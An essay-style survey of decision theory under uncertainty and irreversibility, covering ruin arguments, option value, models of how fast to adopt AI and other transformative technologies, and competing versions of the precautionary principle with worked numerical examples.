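Few technologies are as easy to discard as a share option. Suppose that a failed trial leaves half of the harm behind. Trying the technology worth +10 or −10 is then worth 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it is still worthwhile. But suppose a version with twice the benefit does four times the harm, +20 or −40. Trying that version is worth 10 − 10 − 1 = −1. Here the greater uncertainty lowers the value of a trial, even though people can abandon the technology, because half of the harm remains and the harm has grown faster than the benefit.

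### Losses that end the game

A loss can also make it impossible to try anything else. Imagine a gambler who stakes everything on each round of a game. She has a 90 percent chance of tripling her money and a 10 percent chance of losing it all, so on average her money grows 2.7 times per round. After fifty rounds the chance that she is still playing is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 percent.

A thousand such gamblers who agreed to share their winnings would probably all end up rich, because about five would survive with enormous fortunes. But one gambler playing alone will almost certainly end up with nothing, so the average is a good guide only for gamblers who share their winnings.

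A civilization is in the position of the lone gambler, and the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors base their ruin argument on this. They call ruin an "absorbing barrier", a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that people should not weigh such a loss against benefits at all. The paper measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as an infinite harm. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which the finite benefits of a technology cannot offset. They add that a risk that looks acceptable once will look acceptable again, and that people who keep taking such risks will eventually be ruined, which is true unless the risks shrink fast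 enough.

They also argue that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious. Suppose a technology's possible effects follow a bell curve with an average of +1, on a scale where −3 or lower means ruin. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ruin is about 0.003 percent. If people trust the model less and double the standard deviation to 2, the chance rises to 2.3 percent, about 700 times higher. The chance of a very good outcome also rises, but that doesn't help anyone if civilization ends.

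For people who are already heading for ruin, the same arithmetic supports taking more risk instead of less. If the average outcome is −5, they have a 2.3 percent chance of staying above −3 when the standard deviation is 1, and a 16 percent chance when it is 2. A football team that is a goal down with a minute left sends its goalkeeper forward for this reason. Deutsch thinks that most past civilizations perished for lack of knowledge, so he could accept Taleb's calculation and say that a civilization that stops learning is like the losing team.

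Taleb and colleagues would apply their rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system and that nobody can reverse. They think we can often tell whether harm could spread this way by looking at how the parts of the system connect, even without knowing what the harm would be. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can prepare for a danger they cannot name. A government that knew nothing about how a new organism might do damage could still ask whether anyone could contain it.

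On this test, nuclear power in small amounts does not qualify. A meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is mostly local and well studied, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. In large amounts nuclear power might qualify. Genetically modified crops qualify even in small amounts, according to Taleb and colleagues. The crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate them. They also reach nearly everyone's food. In 2014 they made up almost 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of soybeans. Taleb and colleagues consider selective breeding, which farmers have practised for thousands of years, much safer because it happened slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety would die out locally before it could spread.

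This shows at most that a mistake with modified crops could be widespread and permanent, which is not enough to make it ruinous. Rabbits in Australia are widespread and probably permanent, but they have not ruined the country. To get from an irreversible change in some plants to the end of civilization, we need a reason to think that the whole food supply could fail and that people could not switch to other crops. Taleb and colleagues mention the Irish potato famine as an example of the danger of relying on a single variety. The famine killed about a million people, but the rest of the world could still send food, and it happened without genetic engineering.

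One can also object to the argument itself, because every activity has some chance of causing ruin. A rule against any chance above zero would forbid both acting and refraining, as with the pencil that nobody can prove is safe to drop.

Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero. They argue that ordinary small events must be safe because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for billions of years. This is reasonable for pencils, but less useful for new technologies, which have no such record. It also means giving up the claim that ruin is infinitely bad. In the same paper they write that a rise in the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 "is not quite worrisome", but if ruin were infinitely bad, either chance would be infinitely worrying. Since they too treat very small probabilities as negligible, we have to ask how large the probability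 is for a particular technology.

If ruin counts as an infinite harm, then reducing the chance of ruin counts as an infinite benefit. Suppose a new kind of rocket adds a one in a million chance of ruin, because somebody might misuse it, but removes a three in a million chance by making it possible to deflect asteroids. Someone who refuses every avoidable risk of ruin must reject the rocket, although civilization is safer with it. It makes more sense to choose whatever gives the lowest total chance of ruin, and only then to consider ordinary benefits. This rule is still too strict if people apply it strictly, because they would have to give up everything else they value to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. But it keeps the part of the ruin argument that is right, which is that large ordinary gains cannot compensate for a substantial chance of losing everything.

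### The value of waiting

A third option lies between adopting a technology and rejecting it, which is to wait and decide later. Suppose that an invention has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of doing irreversible harm worth −80. Going ahead now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1,

so it seems worth doing. Now suppose that waiting costs 2, because people go without the benefits for a while, but reveals whether the invention is dangerous. They then go ahead only if it is safe, and waiting is worth

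0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble, worth 1, but have lost 2 by delaying, so waiting is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry published the same result that year. Flooding a valley to make a reservoir can be postponed but not undone. An official who compares only the average benefits of building now and never building ignores the chance to learn more before deciding, and so will be too quick to build.

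Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the argument has the same mathematical form as a theory of ordinary business investment by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, so it does not depend on timidity or a special love of nature. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 and makes one machine a year, which sells for £100 this year. The only risk is a low price for machines. From next year the price will be either £150 or £50 for good, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth £100 + £100/0.1 = £1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of £100. If the owner waits a year, she will build only if the price has gone up. Her sales will then be worth £150 + £150/0.1 = £1,650, for a profit of £650. Because the price has an even chance of going up, waiting brings an expected profit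 of half that amount, which is worth about £295 today, almost three times the profit from building now.

Irreversibility does not always favour delay either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that an irreversible project may still be the right choice, because the option value is only one of the costs. In the invention example, perfect knowledge is worth 8, the expected harm it would prevent. If waiting cost 9, people should go ahead at once, even though waiting would reveal the truth. Economists have also found exceptions where the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build.

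People seem to understand the value of waiting. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested Henry's prediction that someone who expects to learn more before a later choice will commit less today, and found strong support for it.

Waiting may also cause irreversible losses, as when patients die while regulators study a medicine that they later approve. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, showed that people should start with a smaller policy if they might be unable to scale it down later, and with a larger one if they might be unable to scale it up. If both are possible, the best starting size could be smaller or larger. We therefore have to consider which losses from delay would be irreversible, as well as whether adopting the technology would be.

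In practice, waiting rarely reveals everything or nothing. Let *r* be the chance that, if the invention is dangerous, people find out while they wait. If they find nothing, they go ahead. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *r*) × 80 − 2 = 8*r* − 1.

This is higher than 1, the value of going ahead now, if *r* is above 25 percent. A fairly low chance of discovering the danger is enough to justify the delay here because the danger is so much larger than the benefit. But if nobody has thought of the danger, it may be hard to tell whether *r* is 50 percent or 1 percent.

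Waiting can also help even if no one learns whether the danger is real. If people use the time to build a defence that would halve the harm, going ahead afterwards is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 3, which is still better than going ahead now. A general defence, such as spare hospital beds, might reduce even an unforeseen harm.

### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

A society can adopt a technology in some sectors before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast a technology should spread, with AI as their main example. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they continue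 to suffer damage. The damage grows with the technology's power, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable tool.

Their illustration starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. To get this figure, they doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so as to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it has about a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, so each year without one makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and 3 percent after forty. If disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces.

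The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as the danger seems less likely. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, every sector should be using the new one after about forty years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost sixty years.

The model implies that people should adopt a better technology more slowly because of how it values the distant future. It discounts future gains and losses by 4 percent a year. A permanent loss that starts at £1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year is then equivalent to losing about £71 today. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, it is equivalent to losing £500. The benefits of the technology grow in the same way, but a year's delay forgoes only one year of them, while the damage continues forever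 if a sector gets stuck with a harmful technology. So when growth is fast, it becomes more important to avoid getting stuck than to start early.

This result is less robust than it looks, because 3.8 percent is so close to the discount rate of 4 percent. If we raise the discount rate to 5 percent and change nothing else, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so people should adopt the better technology sooner, as one would expect. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. The case for adopting gradually still holds after all these changes, but the advice to go more slowly as the technology gets better does not.

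Private companies would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would therefore be among the first to adopt the technology. The ideal remedy in the model is a separate tax for each sector, but a government may not know enough to set one. It can still do better than not intervening by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more time has passed without a disaster.

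### Harms that show only in use

All this assumes that people learn by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, news of the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people may recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But some harms appear only when people use a technology, and some only after very many people have used it for a long time.

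David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have been built around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a government could easily have kept cities from becoming dependent on cars, but it would not yet have seen the traffic jams, smog and suburbs that cars would bring.

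Fisher and Hanemann discuss the same difficulty for land and natural resources. An oil company off the coast of California cannot find out how much oil is there without drilling. They agree that the case for some development is stronger when development is the only way to learn. But they think such cases are less common than they seem, because the main uncertainty is usually about the environment. Biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann also point out that a small amount of development, such as a few exploratory wells, may be enough.

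With inventions, a small trial can be far better than either waiting or going ahead. Take the invention with a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth −80, and suppose that waiting teaches nothing. Instead, people try it on a twentieth of the population, for the same cost of 2. If it is dangerous, they suffer a twentieth of the harm and stop. The trial is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 − 2 = 6.6,

nearly as much as waiting would be worth if it revealed the truth. But this works only if the harm stays within the trial and is visible at that scale. A trial of a contagious germ might do the full harm. A trial of CFC refrigerators in one town would have found nothing wrong with them, because the damage to the ozone layer came from the whole world's use over decades.

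Waiting to use CFCs would hardly have helped either. Rowland began to ask what happened to them after he heard about Lovelock's measurements, and Lovelock would have had nothing to measure if nobody had used them.

The advice therefore depends on how much people learn from use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, concludes that discovering AI's harms through real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because people then find the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the harder case where people learn only by making an irreversible commitment, with the release of genetically modified organisms as his example. He finds that the usual reason for holding back can disappear. Taleb would object if the commitment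 can cause ruin, because nobody would then be left to use what was learned.

Two MIT economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo, have tried to combine both kinds of learning. Their paper *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more from use and from the passage of time. In their model, the company has more to gain than society does, or less to lose, and may know things the regulator does not. It will normally go up to the limit. If it stops short, it has probably seen something worrying enough to outweigh its stronger incentive to continue, so stopping is good for society too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it had controlled the technology itself with only its own knowledge. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly recommended a fixed tax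 on risky research together with a firm limit on experiments.

A speed limit is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma because it lets people learn from a technology while it is still small enough to control. But to decide where to set the limit, the regulator needs some idea of how likely the harm is and how large it could be, and nobody has that information for unforeseen dangers. A limit that rises whenever nothing has gone wrong also gives little protection against a harm that stays hidden until the technology is widespread.

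Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their view to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Looking back from June 2026, they think the call was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. Only the second reason is a good one. In the invention example, going ahead without waiting causes no harm nine times out of ten, even though waiting would have been the better choice if it revealed whether the invention was harmful. What people learned by building stronger systems is more relevant, because it bears on whether a pause would have taught them as much.

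### Waiting without a stable status quo

The case for waiting also assumes that waiting is safe, which Cowen denies. He thinks that most living Americans grew up in an unusual period, when their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. He thinks both conditions are ending, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He considers whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land safely, and answers that we will face that kind of uncertainty whatever we do about AI, so we had better get something in return. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, and that if Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the technology with the same dangers. He saw no prospect of an international agreement.

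We can add his point to the earlier calculation. Suppose that while one country waits, there is a chance *s* that a rival introduces the invention anyway, before anyone has learned whether it is dangerous. Everybody then faces the original gamble, and the country that waited has paid 2 for nothing. If waiting would otherwise reveal the truth, it is worth

(1 − *s*) × 9 + *s* × 1 − 2 = 7 − 8*s*.

Waiting is better than going ahead now as long as *s* is below 75 percent. So, at least with these numbers, waiting is pointless if a rival will almost certainly act, but not merely because one might.

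The two difficulties are more serious together. If waiting has a chance *r* of exposing a real danger, it is better than going ahead only when *r* × (1 − *s*) is above 25 percent. Suppose waiting has a 40 percent chance of exposing the danger, and there is a 50 percent chance that rivals hold back for long enough. Either chance might justify a delay if the other were certain, but their product is 20 percent, so going ahead is better. If a treaty raised the chance of restraint to 70 percent, the product would be 28 percent and waiting would be better.

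The same formula leaves out a danger on the other side. If two countries race ahead because each expects the other to, *s* is high only because of their own choices. Each may be right that it cannot gain by waiting alone, but both may be worse off than if they had waited together. Cowen's argument is therefore much stronger as advice to one country or company than as advice to everyone at once.

The lack of a stable status quo can also support precaution. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that doing nothing about climate change is not a neutral default, because people keep adding carbon dioxide to the air. Cutting emissions would therefore keep the climate closer to conditions people know than carrying on as before. With AI, carrying on as before means building ever more capable systems. Cowen is right that nobody can choose to keep the world of 2023, but people can still choose how quickly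 it changes. Going more slowly may let them learn about some dangers in time, though it also exposes them for longer to whatever dangers the old world already had.

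## What the precautionary principle says and whether it is coherent

To compare waiting with going ahead, people need at least rough probabilities. Supporters of the precautionary principle have good reason to want a rule for situations where nobody has any. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved the connection. By the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

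People often sum up the principle as "better safe than sorry", which is hard to disagree with but also hard to apply. Governments and campaigners have written many versions that are more precise, and these differ so much that someone can reasonably accept one and reject another.

### Threat, evidence and response

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence that some activity will cause it, and a response. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) starts from this analysis. For example, a government might require a pesticide's maker to pay for field trials if laboratory tests suggest that the pesticide kills bees. Or it might ban the sale of any pesticide that could conceivably wipe out bees. Both rules are precautionary principles, but the pesticide industry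 could survive only the first.

The best-known version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but requires very little else. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as the reason. A government could instead say that the precautions would cost too much.

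The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference held by the Science and Environmental Health Network, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, however small or temporary, and calls for precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public" (quoted in Grant and Quiggin 2012, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*).

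Turner and Hartzell note that the main part of the statement does not imply that sentence, because "precautionary measures should be taken" leaves open who should take them and who should pay. It also leaves open what the measures are. An oil company could take precautions by declining to drill, making a spill less likely, limiting the damage from a spill, or setting up a cleanup fund in advance.

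Rio and the main part of Wingspread apply only once somebody has identified a threat, and the uncertainty they mention is about whether that threat is real. So under either text, unpredictability alone is not a reason to stop. In 1930 nobody had suggested that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, so a government following either text would have let manufacturers go ahead. Putting the burden of proof on Midgley would have changed this only if he had been required to rule out harms nobody had thought of, which no inventor can do.

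Lowering the standard of evidence causes trouble too. If the slightest hint of harm counts as a threat, then every risky activity is threatening. But if regulators ask for preliminary evidence, Turner and Hartzell observe, the principle may fail in the very cases of scientific uncertainty for which people wanted it. (They add that hints can mislead. People long believed that forest fires always harmed the environment, and ecologists now think otherwise.)

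A version of the precautionary principle that responds to unpredictability must either demand proof that no unsuspected harm exists or accept the mere possibility of harm as enough to justify precaution. Taleb and colleagues come close to demanding such proof. They require whoever proposes an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, but only where people already suspect a risk of severe global harm.

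Some lawyers now apply the principle to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their evidence is that experts generally accept that the probability is above zero, though they disagree about what it is. They derive a duty to act by combining the principle's "no excuse for delay" with the right to life in human rights law. If any probability above zero were enough, states would have the same duty about countless other dangers. But the paper also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such expert opinion is stronger evidence than a bare possibility, but weaker than the studies that linked asbestos to lung disease.

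### Jonas and the bad prognosis

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave unpredictability a much larger role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that uncertainty about the distant effects of technology must itself become the basis of a new rule. He wrote, in the English edition as quoted by Turner and Hartzell, that people must give greater heed to the "prophecy of doom" than to the "prophecy of bliss".

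Jonas's rule is about how to act when nobody can tell whose predictions are right. He did not claim that the prophets of doom are right more often. One of his reasons for the rule, as *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books summarizes it, was that our power to change the world is growing fast while our ability to foresee the results shrinks. He also argued that decisions that look small become part of a common practice, and that their effects build up in ways that past experience can hardly help us calculate. Finally, he held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

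In a passage that Gabriel (2018) reproduces in German in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, Jonas argues that a person may sometimes stake everything that other people have to prevent the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. He thought the great ventures of technology do not meet this condition, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have rather than to save what exists or end something intolerable.

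Bertrand Guillaume (2019) stresses in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that Jonas's ethics goes far beyond the usual precautionary principle. Governments that follow the principle adopt provisional measures and revise them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, so he wanted people to imagine the worst and let fear guide them, even if a disaster was only possible.

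Turner and Hartzell object that Jonas never explains how much more weight the bad prognosis deserves, which can determine whether a technology seems worth accepting. A technology with an even chance of a gain of 30 or a loss of 10 is worth 15 − 10 = 5 on average if we count the loss double, but 15 − 20 = −5 if we count it four times over. Jonas seems to have wanted to give the bad prognosis unlimited weight where human survival is at stake, which leads to the same difficulty as treating ruin as an infinite harm.

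Jonas's exception for preventing the greatest evil is also wider than he thought. Research on smallpox was an attempt to end something intolerable. If Deutsch is right that civilizations usually perish because they know too little, much of science is an attempt to save what exists, and Jonas's rule would permit it. Jonas does not say which prophecy of doom to heed when people might perish either from an invention or for lack of it.

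### A virus and its cure

Suppose some virologists want to alter an animal virus to learn which mutations would let it spread among people. Their work might lead to a vaccine before such a virus appears in nature, but the altered virus might also escape and start a pandemic.

A strong precautionary principle forbids this research, because a leak could kill millions of people, but it also forbids banning the research, because without a vaccine a natural outbreak could kill millions too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection, the best-known one to strong versions of the principle, in 2003. In a passage quoted by Grant and Quiggin, he writes that the principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all", because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between. According to Sunstein, people who get a clear answer from it must be ignoring some of the risks.

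A supporter could reply that the principle is about actions, and that causing a pandemic is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people share this intuition, which may justify a somewhat stricter standard for the laboratory. But a government ban on the research is also an action, and the difference between doing and allowing will hardly matter to the people who would have received the vaccine.

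Manson objects to a version of the precautionary principle he calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires precautions. He compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for unbelief might be eternal. Critics of Pascal answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only out of prudence. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For all anyone knows, a ban would drive an angry virologist to repeat the work in a secret laboratory with worse equipment.

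Sunstein's objection applies only when there are real risks on both sides, but Manson's applies even when all the evidence is on one side, since someone can always imagine a precaution ending in disaster. A stricter standard of evidence answers Manson's objection, because it excludes the angry virologist, but not Sunstein's, because laboratory leaks and natural pandemics have both happened.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that people cannot accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count.

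Suppose the worst realistic outcomes for the virus research, with made-up numbers, are these:

| Option | Worst realistic outcome |
|---|---|
| Allow the research | 10 million people die after a leak |
| Ban the research | 8 million people die in a natural pandemic without a vaccine |

Maximin alone would recommend the ban. But Gardiner's conditions do not hold, because the worst outcome under the ban is unacceptable and people care very much about the vaccine. His principle does not apply here, so it avoids Sunstein's contradiction. It would apply if the virologists only wanted a slightly better remedy for the common cold. The worst result of a ban would then be that people go on having colds, so the principle would forbid the research.

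The condition about probabilities is also open to dispute. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. People can therefore make at least a rough estimate of how often leaks happen, and someone who trusts that estimate does not need maximin.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, keeps the principle for a wider range of cases but restricts how people may use it. He requires proportionality, which means that people should match the precaution to the threat. This includes consistency, so the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. It also includes preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

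To apply this to the virus, we have to choose a standard of evidence. Suppose a threat counts if scientists understand how it would arise and something similar has happened before. Leaks meet that standard. Whether the ban also creates a threat depends on whether research of this kind has ever helped anyone make a vaccine, and virologists disagree about that. If it has, the ban fails the consistency test, and the government should look for a precaution that passes, such as a more secure laboratory or a harmless stand-in for the virus, and choose the cheaper of these if they protect people equally well. If the research has never helped, the ban passes, though a cheaper precaution might still be preferable. Steel's test therefore makes the dispute depend on evidence that virologists can investigate, though it doesn't settle the dispute itself.

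Martin Peterson, a philosopher of decision theory, made a more formal charge of incoherence in 2006. He showed that a principle requiring people always to prefer the option less likely to be fatal conflicts with other requirements that he thought any rational person should accept. One of these is that a loss of something else can outweigh a small enough reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that people may be unable to compare such different goods on a single scale, and that Peterson treated uncertainty too narrowly and misdescribed the principle. His proof still works against anyone who gives safety absolute priority, but not against Gardiner or Steel, who generally do not.

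Gardiner and Steel both avoid paralysis by requiring some reason to take a danger seriously. Gardiner excludes unrealistic outcomes, and Steel requires people who apply the principle to set a standard of evidence. Nobody can show that a danger is realistic, or give evidence for it, before someone has thought of it. If the altered virus had an effect that no virologist had imagined, neither version would have called for precautions against it.

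### Learning from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin try to account for unforeseen dangers. They consider a choice between an option whose possible results people understand well and one whose results depend heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, they argue, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harm from the unfamiliar option, and the precautionary principle can correct this bias.

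An official who has often discovered possibilities she had overlooked has good reason to think she is overlooking some now, even though she cannot foresee what they are. She may also notice that this happens only with some kinds of project, and so decide which of her calculations to trust.

Grant and Quiggin test the idea on a project with a hidden hazard, and we can put numbers into their model. Suppose a new crop spray would bring £10 million in benefits, and the official knows of a one in four chance that it will do £20 million of damage. By her calculation, approving it is worth

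£10 million − 0.25 × £20 million = £5 million.

She does not know that there is also a 30 percent chance that the spray is of a more dangerous type. The chance of damage would still be one in four, but the damage would be £100 million. Someone who knew this would calculate that approval is worth

£10 million − 0.25 × (0.7 × £20 million + 0.3 × £100 million) = −£1 million.

The official could commission a £1 million study that would reveal the type. The study is worth buying. If she approves only the ordinary type, the result is worth 0.7 × £5 million − £1 million = £2.5 million. But from what she knows, the study looks like a waste of money, because she would approve the spray whatever it found.

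Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the principle rules out any plan that is open to unpleasant surprises, provided that a secure option exists. Here the secure option is to reject the spray, with no gain or loss. They agree with the critics that without a secure option the principle might rule out everything. But the strong form also rules out the study, because the official could end up £1 million worse off if she paid for it and then had to reject the spray. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse. Their modified form allows a plan that is open to unpleasant surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, such as rejecting the spray after the study. They prove that when such a fallback exists and an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not, the modified form does better on average than the strong form.

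The model also provides an argument for the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. Suppose the company receives all the benefits of the spray and the public suffers all the damage. If the regulator approves sprays by default, the company has no reason to pay for a study, because a study could only get its product rejected. If the regulator rejects any spray without a study, the company can expect to gain 0.7 × £10 million − £1 million = £6 million by commissioning one, so it has a reason to look for dangers.

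This works only if a study can find the danger. In Grant and Quiggin's model a study always finds it, but no study in 1930 would have revealed what CFCs do to ozone. The result also depends on how bad the surprise is. If the dangerous type of spray did £50 million of damage instead of £100 million, approving it without a study would be worth £2.75 million, more than either form of the principle would achieve. The official cannot know which case she is in, because she has never thought of the dangerous type. The argument also assumes that most surprises are unpleasant, which is true of large construction projects, but the little evidence available suggests it is not true of regulation.

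### Giving weight to "none of the above"

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) work out what someone must assume about the unknown for the safe option to be the best choice. Standard decision theory has a person list the possible states of the world and treats anything not on the list as impossible. Dominitz and Manski add a residual state, *r*, for whatever the list leaves out, much like the catch-all.

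Each state *s* on the list gets a weight *μ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, and the residual state gets a weight *μ*(*r*). The weight, called a degree of membership, expresses how fully a person counts the state as possible. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one, so a person can give more weight to the unknown without lowering the weights of the states she has listed.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate the need for a residual state with a study of American monetary policy by Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent. Cogley and Sargent modelled the central bank as if, at the end of 1959, it had given a 1 percent probability to each of two economic theories that nobody had yet developed. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to treat those theories as part of a residual state.

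Call the unfamiliar option *e* and the safe option *f*. Let *A* be the total advantage of *e* over *f* in the listed states, with the advantage in each state multiplied by its weight. Nobody knows how either option would turn out in the residual state, but suppose people can set limits. If something unlisted happens, *f* will turn out better than *e* by at least *δ*₁ and at most *δ*₂. Someone who adds up weighted welfare across all the states should then choose the safe option if

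*A* ≤ *μ*(*r*) × *δ*₁,

and the unfamiliar one if *A* ≥ *μ*(*r*) × *δ*₂. Between these values the method gives no answer.

Suppose a new technology is 10 units better than the old one if all goes well, a state with a weight of 1, and 8 units worse if a known hazard occurs, a state with a weight of 0.5. Then *A* = 1 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. Let the residual state have a weight of 0.2. If the old technology would be between 10 and 100 units better in that state, the two thresholds are 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.2 × 100 = 20. Because 6 lies between them, the method gives no answer. If the old technology would be at least 40 units better, the lower threshold rises to 8, which is greater than *A*, so the old technology is the better choice. This method therefore justifies precaution only if people know that any surprise would be at least fairly bad, not just that it might be terrible.

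The method has a weakness that Dominitz and Manski do not discuss, which is that its result can depend on how people divide up the possible states. If someone splits "all goes well" into success in a wet year and success in a dry year, and gives each a weight of 1, *A* rises from 6 to 16. The safe option no longer wins, although nothing about the technology has changed. The principle of indifference fails for a similar reason. People could avoid the problem by dividing the old weight between the new states, but then they would be treating the weights much like probabilities.

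Dominitz and Manski also use a method based on regret, which is how much better the other option would have been. For each option, a person finds the state with the greatest weighted regret, and she chooses the option for which this figure is smaller. Splitting a state does not affect the result. By this method the safe option wins if *μ*(*r*) × *δ*₂ is at least as large as both

- the greatest weighted advantage of *e* in any single listed state, and
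- −*μ*(*r*) × *δ*₁, which is the most that someone who chose *f* could regret missing a pleasant surprise.

With the limits of 10 and 100, the maximum regret is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for choosing the new technology and 10 for choosing the old one, which happens if all would have gone well with the new one. The safe option therefore wins, this time because of the worst possible surprise.

Dominitz and Manski apply both methods to Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution. They represent an option "subject to unfavorable surprises" by assuming that *δ*₁ is not negative and *δ*₂ is relatively large. This assumption is stronger than Grant and Quiggin's because it means the safe option does at least as well as the unfamiliar one in every surprise, not just in most.

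Unpredictability alone does not justify that assumption. If all we know is that surprises could be good or bad, the natural limits are symmetrical, say from −100 to 100. The safe option then cannot win when we add up weighted welfare, since *μ*(*r*) × *δ*₁ is −20 and *A* is positive. When we compare regrets, the two options tie at 20. If the best surprise could be slightly larger than the worst, at 120, the unfamiliar option wins because its regret is 20 and the safe option's is 24. If we set no limits, both regrets are infinite and the comparison gives no guidance, which is Sunstein's objection to the principle.

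To get an answer, people need to know something about the surprises, even if they cannot say what the surprises will be. Dominitz and Manski suggest that people may have such knowledge about climate change. If people are right to fear that warming will exceed the forecasts of every existing model, they know roughly in which direction the danger lies. Earlier studies that compared policies across six climate models would then be too optimistic, and cutting emissions aggressively may be the safe option.

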